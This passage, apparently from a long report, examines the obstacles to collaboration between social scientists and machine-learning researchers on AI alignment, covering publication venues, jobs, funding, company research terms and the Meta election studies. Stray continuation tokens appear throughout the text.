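| Publication, if accepted | July 2025 | December 2025 | Perhaps autumn 2026 |

To meet the ICML deadline, the team would have to cut almost nine weeks from its schedule. Ethics approval is required, and the student can't train a model without ratings, so the obvious step to drop is testing the questions. The methodologist would then become an adviser on an untested questionnaire. Waiting for NeurIPS would leave time for testing but add three and a half months, which the student may not have if another group is working on the same idea.

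The team next has to choose between NeurIPS and a journal, because many journals won't publish a paper that has already appeared in full in conference proceedings. A NeurIPS acceptance in September would help the student apply for jobs that autumn, but might count for little in the methodologist's department. A journal article would help the methodologist more, but if it took about 18 months, as the Leahey paper did between draft and publication, the student might have left the university by then.

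The delay also harms some results more than others. By autumn 2026, few readers would care how a chatbot from early 2025 had scored. A finding about how an earlier question changes people's ratings would still be useful, because people change more slowly than models. The engineer therefore loses more by waiting than the methodologist, who has more to lose by rushing.

Teams have published both at conferences and in journals. The researchers who tested five labelling screens collected their data at the end of 2022 and published at a language-processing conference in 2023. The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016, and the main results appeared in *Nature* in 2018.

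### How many jobs are there?

Joint research may not lead to a job that makes up for an awkward publication record. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022), Vael Gates, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science, warned other social scientists not to count on getting a job. Gates argued that people had read too much into the title of Irving and Askell's 2019 paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Gates thought the paper described a role with few openings ("0-2 per year?"), for which employers wanted some of the best quantitative cognitive scientists or neuroscientists. Such people run experiments on human participants, write their own code and sometimes publish in computer science.

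Gates was close to the ideal candidate, having run an experiment with thousands of participants and worked with computer scientists at Berkeley. OpenAI and Ought, another research organisation, were hiring for similar work in 2019, and by 2022 DeepMind was filling a single post. Someone who applied for it told Gates that the early stages covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but not research on people, so a social scientist trained only in surveys might have been rejected at that point.

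Gates also didn't find the work appealing. Gates had gone into psychology to learn how people think, and experiments in which people imitate AI systems as closely as possible reveal little about that. Other psychologists may feel the same, and if so, more job openings would not be enough to attract them.

Several readers disagreed with the post. One thought that AI safety could absorb 5,000 or more social scientists over 30 years. Another, who had worked on AI projects for the British government, had found sociologists "massively useful" there but said that people get such work largely through personal contacts. Gates's favourite criticism was that the post "conflates job security with true demand", since the field might need a hundred social scientists even if employers are paying for two.

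Vacancies in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the market has grown. Microsoft advertised three posts in late 2025 and Anthropic advertised one in March 2026, which is more in about half a year than Gates estimated for a whole year. But four advertisements are a small sample, and Gates's estimate was a guess. It also covered only jobs running experiments on people alongside machine-learning researchers, whereas the advertised posts were mainly for studying AI systems. The estimate may still be right for the jobs it covered.

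### Credit for data work

Social scientists in a joint project usually contribute most to the data, because they choose the participants and write the questions. This work is unlikely to help their careers in a field that gives most of its credit for models. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, in areas such as health and conservation, where mistakes can do serious harm. Their paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, calls data the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI".

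The study mainly examines what it calls data cascades, in which an early problem with the data causes further problems later. Sambasivan and colleagues report a prevalence of 92% and attribute the cascades to common practices that undervalue data quality. They say cascades are often avoidable but hard to see when they start. Something similar could happen with preference data if annotators read "helpful" in different ways and the developer discovers this only after training.

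The interviews were not about alignment, and they took place before companies started spending heavily on human feedback for chatbots. They are good evidence of what practitioners experienced, but not of how conference reviewers or hiring committees judge data work. Alignment research has at least one encouraging case. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* mentions that PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings, won a best paper award at NeurIPS.

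### Interdisciplinary grants

Most evidence on larger numbers of researchers comes from other parts of science. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The data were unusually good because this single scheme covered every discipline and the council supplied data on failed proposals as well as successful ones.

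Applicants had chosen from a list of 1,238 research fields and given each field they chose a percentage share of the proposal. Bromham and her co-authors turned these shares into a score with a method that ecologists use to measure biodiversity. The score is 0 for a proposal in one field and rises towards 1 when the fields are far apart and have equal shares, so a project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

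The higher the score, the less likely the council was to fund the proposal. The fitted relationship was

$$P(\text{funded}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1.355 + 0.403\,d}}$$

where d is the score. This gives a success rate of 20.5% for a proposal in a single field and 14.7% for one at the far end of the scale. The pattern held in nearly all fields and didn't depend on the type of university or the number of investigators.

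Bromham and colleagues could not tell why interdisciplinary proposals were funded less often. Reviewers may have been unable to judge the parts outside their own field, but the proposals may also have been less focused or weaker on average. For a joint project on human values, finding reviewers who can judge all the fields involved would help only with the first problem. A general scheme like the Australian one would probably score such a project as highly interdisciplinary, since most classifications place survey research and machine learning far apart. A fund devoted to alignment may treat it quite differently, because its proposals all address the same problem and reviewers might expect several disciplines.

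### Fewer papers and more citations

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied what happens to researchers who do interdisciplinary work. Their sample was 854 scientists at 52 American research centres with ties to industry, who had published about 32,000 articles by 2005. They measured how interdisciplinary an article was from its references:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

Here pᵢ is the share of references to field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between fields i and j, which is 1 for a field and itself. Suppose that half of a paper's references are to computer science and half to sociology, and that the similarity between the two is 0.1. The score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.45. If the second field were statistics, with a similarity of 0.6, the score would be only 0.20. (The similarities in this example are invented.)

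*The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) summarises published results in which scientists with an interdisciplinarity score 0.10 higher published 9.6% fewer papers over a career and received 6.2% more citations. Individual scientists also published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so differences between people don't fully explain the result. Citations to more interdisciplinary work also varied more, with more highly cited papers and more that hardly anyone cited.

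The loss in papers is modest in absolute terms. The 2015 draft, which estimated a somewhat smaller effect on productivity, compared scientists at the 80th and 20th percentiles of the interdisciplinary scale. The more interdisciplinary scientist published 24 papers instead of 26 but received 297 citations instead of 253. The team found the same pattern when it looked only at the first five years of people's careers. An established professor might accept that trade, but it is less attractive to someone on a short contract, since papers count at once and citations take years to arrive.

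Peer review doesn't seem to have caused the loss in productivity. At the two journals, more interdisciplinary papers did not spend longer under review, and the scientists' working papers that later got published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than the rest. Leahey concluded in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (2017) that most of the loss arises earlier, when researchers plan and carry out the work. They have to learn new concepts and methods, and they misunderstand one another. The direct evidence of poor communication is weak, because it comes from a survey about 68 papers and the differences were not significant at the usual 5% level. But the loss was smaller for people who had worked together before, as one would expect if collaborators learn to understand each other.

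Leahey and a colleague also interviewed 18 humanities scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline. Most said the work took extra mental effort (89%) and more time (78%). The scholars already had tenure, so they could work slowly without endangering their careers.

Researchers who published separate papers in different fields did not face this drawback, and in the 2015 draft they were more productive than others. The imagined team therefore has an incentive to write two papers, one for a survey journal about how people answered and another for a conference about the reward model. Both authors would get credit where they need it, but each paper would cover only half of the connection they set out to study, between the wording of a question and the behaviour of a model.

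It is uncertain how well the study applies to alignment research. Four fifths of the sample worked in science or engineering, and the data end long before language models became common. The team counted only journal articles, which excludes papers at conferences such as ICML. If interdisciplinary scientists published more of their work at conferences, some of the apparent loss may come from this method. But if a department also counts only journal articles, a survey methodologist who publishes at ICML would get no credit for those papers.

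### Do the two fields read each other?

Conferences may also make it harder for social scientists to keep up with AI research. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, used a large database of publications to trace references between fields since 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, but modern ones cite mainly mathematics and computer science. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author who also led the Moral Machine project, mentions a declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science in *evolution of AI*.

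Social scientists' citations of AI research have not kept up with its growth. They are especially unlikely to cite conference papers or work from companies. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank worries that the consequences of new systems could therefore go unnoticed until after their release. The study doesn't show whether social scientists would cite the same work more if it appeared in journals, since they may simply find it too technical. It also predates ChatGPT, and researchers who give opinion polls to language models have since made heavy use of social science data. Citations are also a poor measure of joint research, because someone can cite a Pew survey without speaking to a survey researcher.

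Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the divide between AI safety, which is concerned with controlling advanced systems, and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

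Other results in the paper make the separation between the two communities less clear. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors in this network as mixed, meaning that their papers contained keywords from both fields. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers.

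The paper's abstract also describes the links between the fields as fragile because 5% of papers provide more than 85% of them. The underlying analysis counts authors, not papers, and finds that the top 5% provide 88.1% of the links. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 5% of authors still provided 86.4%. A few very well-connected people would therefore provide most of the links even if the two fields mixed freely.

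The categories are also open to question. Roytburg and Miller's keywords for safety include broad terms such as "explainability" and "validation", which can also appear in papers about ordinary models. Silva and Oduro define safety more narrowly, as research on highly capable systems, and put work on the reliability and explanation of other models in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller accept that a different classification could change their results.

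Safety and ethics are not disciplines, so two computer scientists could write a paper that crosses the divide between them, and a sociologist and an engineer could write a paper that stays on one side. The study doesn't measure how often social scientists and machine-learning researchers collaborate, and it leaves out journals, where many social scientists publish. It does suggest that researchers with different ideas of what matters tend not to write together, which may also be an obstacle for alignment projects.

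### What conferences have changed

In 2024, the machine-learning conference ICML introduced a track for position papers, which argue for a view and don't need new experiments. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter published their case for survey methodology there, and it counts as a full publication. The track had at least three other papers on alignment that year. The track lets social scientists reach machine-learning researchers without first training a model, but a position paper can only recommend joint research.

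NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. The track answers the complaint about data work better, because authors can publish a dataset as their main contribution and reviewers judge it as one. PRISM's award shows that such work can get as much recognition as a new algorithm. But the track keeps the conference's fixed deadlines, so a team that needs two more months to test its questions still has to drop the testing or wait a year.

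Non-archival submission lets researchers present a paper at a conference and still publish it in a journal. The conference reviews the paper but prints only an abstract. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has offered this option partly to accommodate disciplines that value journals. The imagined team could present its study there and also write a journal article for the methodologist's department. The student would gain less, since many computer science departments give more weight to papers in proceedings. FAccT is also small, with 206 papers in 2025 compared with 5,286 at NeurIPS. Most workshops at the large conferences are non-archival too, but they carry less prestige than the main programme.

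A team can avoid conference deadlines by submitting to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that takes papers all year. The team's methodologist would get a journal article, though few survey researchers read that journal.

Invited talks can reach people who don't read survey journals. Frauke Kreuter gave an hour-long invited talk at ICML on 16 July 2025, according to the ICML programme. Her group, the SODA Lab (2025), reports that more than 9,000 people attended the conference. Earlier that year, she gave a keynote at a workshop on human-AI alignment at another large conference. The event page lists her as president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (Kreuter, 2025).

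In the abstract for her ICML talk, *Adaptive Alignment*, Kreuter proposes using decades of survey archives and international studies of values as benchmarks for AI systems. She also argues that norms change, so developers will have to keep updating what they know about people's values, which requires "durable collaborations" between the two fields. A talk like this can make survey research more visible and perhaps more respectable to reviewers. But it doesn't change which work a junior researcher's department gives credit for, and whether it has led to any joint papers is unknown.

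Roytburg and Miller want conferences to go further and set up tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. Mixed reviewers could judge both the questionnaire and the model. Compulsory co-authorship might work less well, because a team could meet the requirement by adding a sociologist's name to a finished paper. Leahey's results also suggest that review may not be the first thing to change, although she did not study machine-learning conferences. If most of the difficulty arises while people are learning to work together, a conference might do more good by reviewing a joint team's plan and then giving the team a year to collect the data.

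## Who controls the money, the data and the right to publish?

A team needs funding to spend a year collecting data, and it also needs the developer's cooperation if it wants to study a commercial model. In September 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans warned in a New York Times article, *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart*, that American social scientists increasingly get their money and jobs from AI companies.

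Farrell, Gopnik and Evans begin with the Industrial Revolution, when people feared that machines were wrecking society and wanted reliable information about what was happening. Economics, sociology and political science grew out of attempts to provide it. The three think AI calls for a similar effort, but the US government has cut funding for these disciplines while AI companies have built their own social science programmes. They expect such programmes to favour the companies' ambitions over the public's interests, because the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it".

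On his blog, Programmable Mutter, Farrell grants that some people in the companies care about the public interest. But he suspects that senior people there also fund social science because the expansion of AI is unpopular and they want the public to accept it. He presents this as his own view, which his co-authors may not share.

### What happened to federal funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds social science mainly through its Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE). According to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, SBE awards about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of federal grants in these fields.

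The White House asked Congress to cut SBE's funding for 2026. Congress refused, and in a January 2026 report it instructed NSF not to cut the directorate's budget by more than 5%. On 3 April, NSF nevertheless announced that it would close SBE in the financial year starting that October, according to a legal complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'*. Later that month, the White House dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board, NPR reported in *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026).

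SBE funding had almost stopped before the directorate closed. Riddle (2026), in *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science*, noted that the government had not formally withdrawn the money, but that SBE had awarded only seven grants by 28 May, compared with hundreds in a normal year. The count comes from Grant Witness, a group that campaigns for science. McMurray (2026), in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*, reported that NSF announced $1.5 billion of new funding opportunities in August, none of them from SBE. NSF told her that the directorate "has not been shut down". In November, researchers and scientific societies sued to prevent the closure.

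The White House explained its position by contrasting cutting-edge technology with "ideologically driven social sciences". Finkelstein, in *FY27 Science Budget*, argues that alarmed academics tell only one side of the policy debate, and that Congress has consistently rejected the most severe cuts. Congress did reject them in the budgets it passed, but SBE's grants had still not restarted by August.

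How much SBE spent on studies of AI is unclear, but its closure would still affect alignment research because it has long supported basic survey research, including the General Social Survey. That survey showed that Americans would rather spend money on "aid for the poor" than on "welfare". A company that wants advice on wording its questions relies on such work but has little reason to pay for it.

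The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported in August that many scientists were seeking money from foundations and private companies because federal funding had become so uncertain.

### What the companies are paying for

In May 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to work on the economic effects of AI. Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes plans to measure those effects, support workers and test new ways of sharing the gains. In June, Anthropic announced a $200 million research fund and $150 million for a fellowship programme. Business Standard's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to study AI's economic impact, job losses* describes the fellowship programme as meant to spread the benefits of AI, not to fund research.

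The two research commitments total $450 million, or almost two years of SBE grants. But neither funder has said how many years the money will cover, and some of it will pay for income support or public jobs in trial programmes. The commitments also fund a much narrower range of subjects than SBE does.

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets five priorities, which include retraining, income support and giving workers a stake in the growth that AI brings. In all five, Anthropic assumes that AI will disrupt the economy and looks for ways to soften the effects. Some of the answers could still cost Anthropic money, since the agenda calls for comparisons of taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation. It also calls for experiments on whether AI works better in a workplace when workers help design how it is used. Anthropic would probably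 have left these subjects out if it wanted only flattering results.

Neither fund's listed priorities include research on what values an AI system should follow. If Farrell, Gopnik and Evans are right that company money draws social scientists towards the companies' questions, these researchers could move from alignment to labour economics, even within the companies' own programmes.

Several people who worked with the companies from outside have moved closer to them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2019 workshop at Stanford, is joining Anthropic as Chief Global Affairs Officer. Divya Siddarth co-founded the non-profit that ran Anthropic's public consultation, and co-wrote the OpenAI Foundation's announcement. OpenAI has "economists in residence" who keep their university posts and work part-time on its research team. These cases fit the claim that companies are attracting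 social scientists, but they don't show how many have left universities. The Anthropic Institute had only around 30 people when it opened, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and not all of them were social scientists.

### The case for working with companies

University researchers can show that a questionnaire misleads annotators, but only a developer can change the questionnaire behind a commercial model. Anthropic ran a pilot fellowship for more than 20 scientists and engineers and used their datasets and tests in training Claude, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. The next round also invites philosophers, cognitive scientists and economists, who will design tests and training tasks for questions without a single checkable answer. It gives fellows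 more influence over Claude than any university could, and pays between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months, which few universities could match.

Companies also hold records of what people ask their models and how they use the answers. Outside researchers can recruit volunteers and watch them use a chatbot, as the PRISM team did, but people may behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

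The need for large samples is a weaker argument. At PRISM's rate of pay, its 1,500 participants cost less than £16,000 before fees and staff costs. A university can afford a study of that size. YouGov's survey of 15,000 people in five countries for Community Alignment would have cost far more, and Meta's money probably made a difference there.

Some company programmes are also a poor fit for studies like PRISM. Anthropic plans to give most projects supported by its new fund $5 million to $30 million each, so the fund can support about 7 to 40 projects. It won't directly fund anything under $1 million. The company's earlier programme offered $10,000 to $50,000, which could pay for a useful experiment on question wording, but the money was for economic research. Anthropic says it moved to large grants partly because it struggled to manage many small ones. Demand for small grants remains high.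 OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* reports more than 400 responses to a call for policy research that awarded $1 million in total.

### The terms on offer

OpenAI (2026) has published the most detailed terms, for the Economic Research Exchange, which it launched in June to give economists access to data on how people use its products. A six-month project would receive a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant, or $70,000 in total. OpenAI calls the terms preliminary, so the signed contracts may differ.

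Researchers on the Exchange keep control of study design and analysis, but they must show OpenAI their intermediate findings and coordinate publication with the company "to ensure accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". Privacy and the law are limited grounds for requesting changes, but "appropriate context" could justify almost any request, including one to add that other studies found smaller harms. The terms set no time limit for reviews and no procedure for resolving disagreements. They also require only one written output, which can be a memo, so a project could meet its obligations without publishing anything.

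The data come under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI says it will never share conversations. It has good reason to refuse, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages and did not agree to let outside academics read about them. An economist can do a lot without conversations, such as measuring whether accountants use ChatGPT more after a new model comes out. But a survey methodologist who wants to know why users prefer some answers to others needs to read the answers, and totals by occupation or country would be of little use.

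Other programmes give researchers more freedom, although less is known about their contracts. Anthropic is offering $5 million for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, and says grantees will "work fully independently" and publish their work as open source. A blog post, SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), describes an OpenAI call for research on teenagers that opened on 8 September, three weeks after the company announced a version of ChatGPT for them. Reviewers are supposed to favour projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not AI companies like them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged the money in November to a research network on AI and children, and that the network's teams control their own conclusions and can publish negative findings.

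| Programme | Who picks the topic | Who may publish | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI lists ten questions and accepts related ones | Researchers, in coordination with OpenAI | OpenAI, which grants access under a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund | Anthropic sets five priorities and accepts other ideas | Anthropic wants partners willing to share findings at key milestones | The research agenda sets no rule |
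| Anthropic's wellbeing grants | Anthropic sets the subject | Grantees, as open source | Anyone can use the finished tests |
| OpenAI's grants on teenagers | OpenAI sets the subject | Terms unconfirmed, but reviewers assess independence | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's network on children | OpenAI funds one subject | The teams, including negative results | Unconfirmed |

In every row, the company sets at least the broad subject, as Farrell, Gopnik and Evans would predict. Public funders also set priorities, but they have less to gain from a particular choice. The terms on publication vary much more. The Exchange gives researchers the most valuable company data in the table, and the company the clearest role in what they publish. The wellbeing grants ask for open publication, and grantees get access to models but no promise of usage data. This pattern is understandable, because a company has more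 to lose when outsiders work with its private records. But it gives researchers the least freedom where nobody else can check their findings.

Researchers can avoid most of these conditions by using a model as any customer would. OpenAI gives some researchers free credits for its publicly available models. They still have to follow the company's usage policies and its policy on sharing and publication, and they learn nothing about how it collected its training data.

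### Facebook's promises to outside researchers

Published terms cannot show how a company will behave once a study is under way, but two partnerships between social scientists and Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, provide some evidence. Both were about social media and democracy rather than alignment, but the researchers faced a similar problem because one company held the data and had an interest in the results.

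The first partnership, Social Science One, began in 2018 with strong protection for the right to publish. Charitable foundations paid for the research, outside academics helped choose the projects, and Facebook gave up the right to approve papers before they appeared. Researchers' access to data was much less well protected. Facebook released the main dataset, which covered links people shared, in early 2020, long after researchers had expected it, and added random noise to the numbers to protect users' privacy. In 2021, the company admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings were unclear, and blamed a technical error.

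Researchers knew about the noise and could allow for it, but they could not allow for the missing users because they did not know any were missing. Even so, the noise meant they could learn little about small groups. If noise typically changes a count by ten, a link that 100,000 people shared is hardly affected, but a link that 12 people shared might appear to have 2 shares or 22. Similar noise in preference data would make it hardest to study minorities, whose views are the easiest for a developer to miss.

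### The 2020 election studies

The second partnership ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Some users stopped using the platforms for a while, some saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order, and some saw no reshared posts. The researchers measured the effects on political attitudes and knowledge. Removing reshared posts, for example, reduced users' political knowledge. The first four papers came out in July 2023.

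Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had been watching the project to test such claims. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings, held 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents.

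In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner, who found the studies rigorous and trustworthy. Wagner did not consider the project a model for others, because the researchers had "independence by permission", meaning they were free wherever Meta had agreed to let them be. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, agrees and notes that Meta's press release used the word "independent" 18 times.

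### Which safeguards worked

The outside academics had the final say over research design and how the papers interpreted the results. Wagner saw this hold in practice. The two sides often disagreed about methods, and the academics accepted some of Meta's advice and rejected some. He saw no sign that Meta's researchers held back on methods.

Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. This gave them one less reason to please Meta, but they needed their universities' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner points out that researchers in many countries couldn't afford to do the same. A rule against company money could leave the work to people at wealthy universities, which would be a particular problem for research on whose values an AI system should follow.

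The academics had their own public relations firm, which helped when Meta wanted to publish a statement by Nick Clegg, one of its senior executives, before the papers came out. Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud, who led the outside team, objected strongly, and Meta waited. But they could not control how Clegg interpreted the results. His statement presented the studies as part of growing evidence that Meta's platforms alone do little to polarise people. Wagner thought that parts of the statement went beyond the evidence, and the journal *Science* objected too.

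The academics had much less control over data. They could inspect the code and watch Meta's researchers run it, but they never had individual users' data on their own computers. They would have had to become temporary employees to get it, which would have ended their financial independence. Meta's researchers therefore ran analyses that the academics would normally have done themselves.

The outsiders also struggled to know what to ask for. The lead researchers on one paper asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, and explained that another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably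 wouldn't volunteer anything more.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. Wagner said in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that someone could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring. An innocent explanation is that the experiments were easier to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order, and a clause giving them control over individual papers would not have changed how the order affected news coverage.

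Meta could block work that threatened users' privacy or broke the law. It also refused to let the academics invent new versions of the feed, so they could test only changes that the company already knew how to make. This restriction weakens the argument that outsiders should work with AI companies because only a developer can change a frontier model. Outsiders gain this advantage only when they can propose a change and see it tested.

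These cases suggest what a social scientist should look for in a contract with an AI company. A right to publish is stronger if the company has a fixed time to object and can object only on grounds of privacy or law. A full list of the data the company holds, including what it has left out, would make researchers less likely to miss something because they asked the wrong question. For preference data, the list should include the instructions given to annotators, the annotators' backgrounds and any comparisons the company discarded. An observer like Wagner cannot force a company to hand over data, but without Wagner the public would not have heard about the network data or the order of the papers. None of the programmes in the table is known to have an observer with similar access.

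### Public money and access to models

Public funding removes the company's interest in the results but can bring in the government's. NSF proposed to keep only those SBE grants that "align with Administration priorities". Roger Beachy, one of the dismissed board members, told NPR that he feared a future board might take orders from the administration, though he thought it too early to know. Producing the research that Farrell, Gopnik and Evans want would therefore require both restoring the $247 million and letting scientists choose the projects without political direction.

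Britain's stated policy is more favourable to the humanities and social sciences. Shah (2026) writes in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* that the Arts and Humanities Research Council supports BRAID, a programme on responsible AI. The council and the British Academy, which Shah runs, have also placed fellows from these disciplines in the AI Security Institute and other parts of government. He doesn't say how much any of this costs. He asks other funders of AI research to reserve a share of their money for human questions, which suggests that many don't yet.

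The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. That is several times what OpenAI's Exchange offers, but far below $5 million, the bottom of the preferred range for Anthropic's new fund. With £450,000, a team could run a careful survey in several countries and train an open model on the answers. AI companies contribute to the Alignment Project, but a government institute runs it, so grantees are less dependent on any single company. Grantees are not known to receive developers' usage or preference data.

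The institute's fellows work alongside people who sometimes test models before release, which gives them a better view of the most advanced models than most university researchers have. But the institute depends on developers for that access, and the fellows' job is to advise on policy, not to collect data on people's values. Public researchers elsewhere mostly have to rely on open models and paid access.

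A law could give researchers access to a company's data without the company's permission. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks to society. It is unclear how much this would help researchers get the preference data used to train a chatbot. Even a broader law of this kind would only let researchers examine the data, and they would still need the developer's agreement to train its model on better answers.

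## What makes a collaboration last?

A team that has money, data and the right to publish may still break up after one paper. That is fine if one paper was enough, but some questions about human values take years to answer. Researchers have to ask people again to learn whether their values have changed, and repeat an experiment to learn whether its result holds for newer models.

### Signs that outsiders can check

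A collaboration between social scientists and machine-learning researchers has lasted if it shows some of these signs:

- The same people publish together repeatedly over several years.
- Some of them have permanent posts that include the joint work.
- They have released data or software that people go on using.
- The work continued after the group lost a grant or a leader left.

The signs of a lasting collaboration don't always appear together. Researchers still use PRISM's ratings, whether or not its team works together again, and a professor with a permanent post can drop a joint project at any time. Surviving a loss is the most convincing sign, because one long grant can produce most of the others. However, only groups that have had a loss can show it. None of the signs measures quality, since colleagues may stay together because they never challenge each other.

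### Projects that span several universities

Most of the evidence on research teams comes from other parts of science. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 NSF-funded projects. Projects whose investigators coordinated more, especially by dividing up tasks and passing on knowledge, had more results, such as new findings, new tools and trained students. Projects with more universities coordinated less and had fewer results.

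Cummings and Kiesler then used a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third, and found that insufficient coordination explained the weaker results of projects with more universities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects at one university average ten results and projects at four universities average seven. If the four-university projects that coordinate as much as the one-university projects also average ten, poor coordination accounts for the whole gap. But Cummings and Kiesler observed the projects and did not assign any of them to coordinate more, so something else, such as difficulty, could explain the pattern. Very difficult projects may need more universities, leave less time for coordination and produce less for other reasons.

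Differences between disciplines did less harm. NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from an American evolutionary biology centre, includes the abstract of a smaller study by Cummings and Kiesler (2005). Among 62 NSF projects, those with investigators from more disciplines reported as many good results as the others, while those with investigators from more universities reported fewer. Meeting in person helped distant researchers slightly. A survey methodologist and an engineer in the same building may therefore work together more easily than two engineers in different cities. However, the disciplines in those projects may have been closer to each other than survey research is to machine learning.

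Cummings and Kiesler examined 3,911 pairs of collaborators in 2008. Pairs who had already done a project together had stronger working ties, and distance and disciplinary differences hampered them less. Leahey's study of interdisciplinary scientists likewise found a smaller loss of productivity among people who had worked together before. Selection probably explains some of this advantage, since people who work badly together seldom start a second project.

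Larger teams have more relationships to maintain. A team of six contains 15 pairs of people, and a team of twelve contains 66. *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013) compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects started and five to nine years later. Larger groups were more productive, but they gained less from their size when their members came from more disciplines or institutions. A company that wants lasting advice on preference data might do better to put two social scientists on a small team than to set up a consortium of twenty.

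All of these studies measured results or working relationships. A project can publish a lot and then end on schedule, so the studies are only indirect evidence about what makes a group last.

### What members of successful networks said

Boix Mansilla, Lamont and Sato (2015), in *Shared Cognitive–Emotional–Interactional Platforms*, studied nine interdisciplinary networks and interviewed 57 of their members about what makes a collaboration last. The networks worked on subjects from juvenile crime to the chemical origins of life, and each had eight to fifteen members from at least three disciplines. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), the MacArthur Foundation and the Santa Fe Institute supported them.

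When members explained what had helped their network succeed, they mentioned intellectual qualities such as open-mindedness and relevant expertise (65%) and a clear common mission (58%). They also mentioned good feelings about one another, such as trust and respect (58%), a convivial atmosphere (53%) and effective leadership (49%). One physicist compared his network to a marriage, with colleagues who drove him up the wall but also did wonderful things. Boix Mansilla and her co-authors conclude that the intellectual, emotional and social sides of such work depend on one another. For example, people who trust each other can admit that they don't understand a term and then learn it.

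Successful networks also described their subject in "optimally ambiguous" terms, which were open enough for each member to see a use for their own research but narrow enough for a real discussion. One network chose the broad subject "successful societies" and narrowed it with a subtitle about how institutions and culture affect health. A joint project on alignment could do the same with "how people judge AI advice". A psychologist could study trust, a survey methodologist could study question wording, and an engineer could train a reward model, all with the same participants.

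Fifty-six percent of the members mentioned the funder's investment. One funder required no particular product and paid for several meetings a year, so members could take their time to find a common problem. One member found this vague at first and later "very freeing". Deadlines could also help. To get its funding renewed after five years, one network wrote a book about what it had learned, and writing it drew the members closer.

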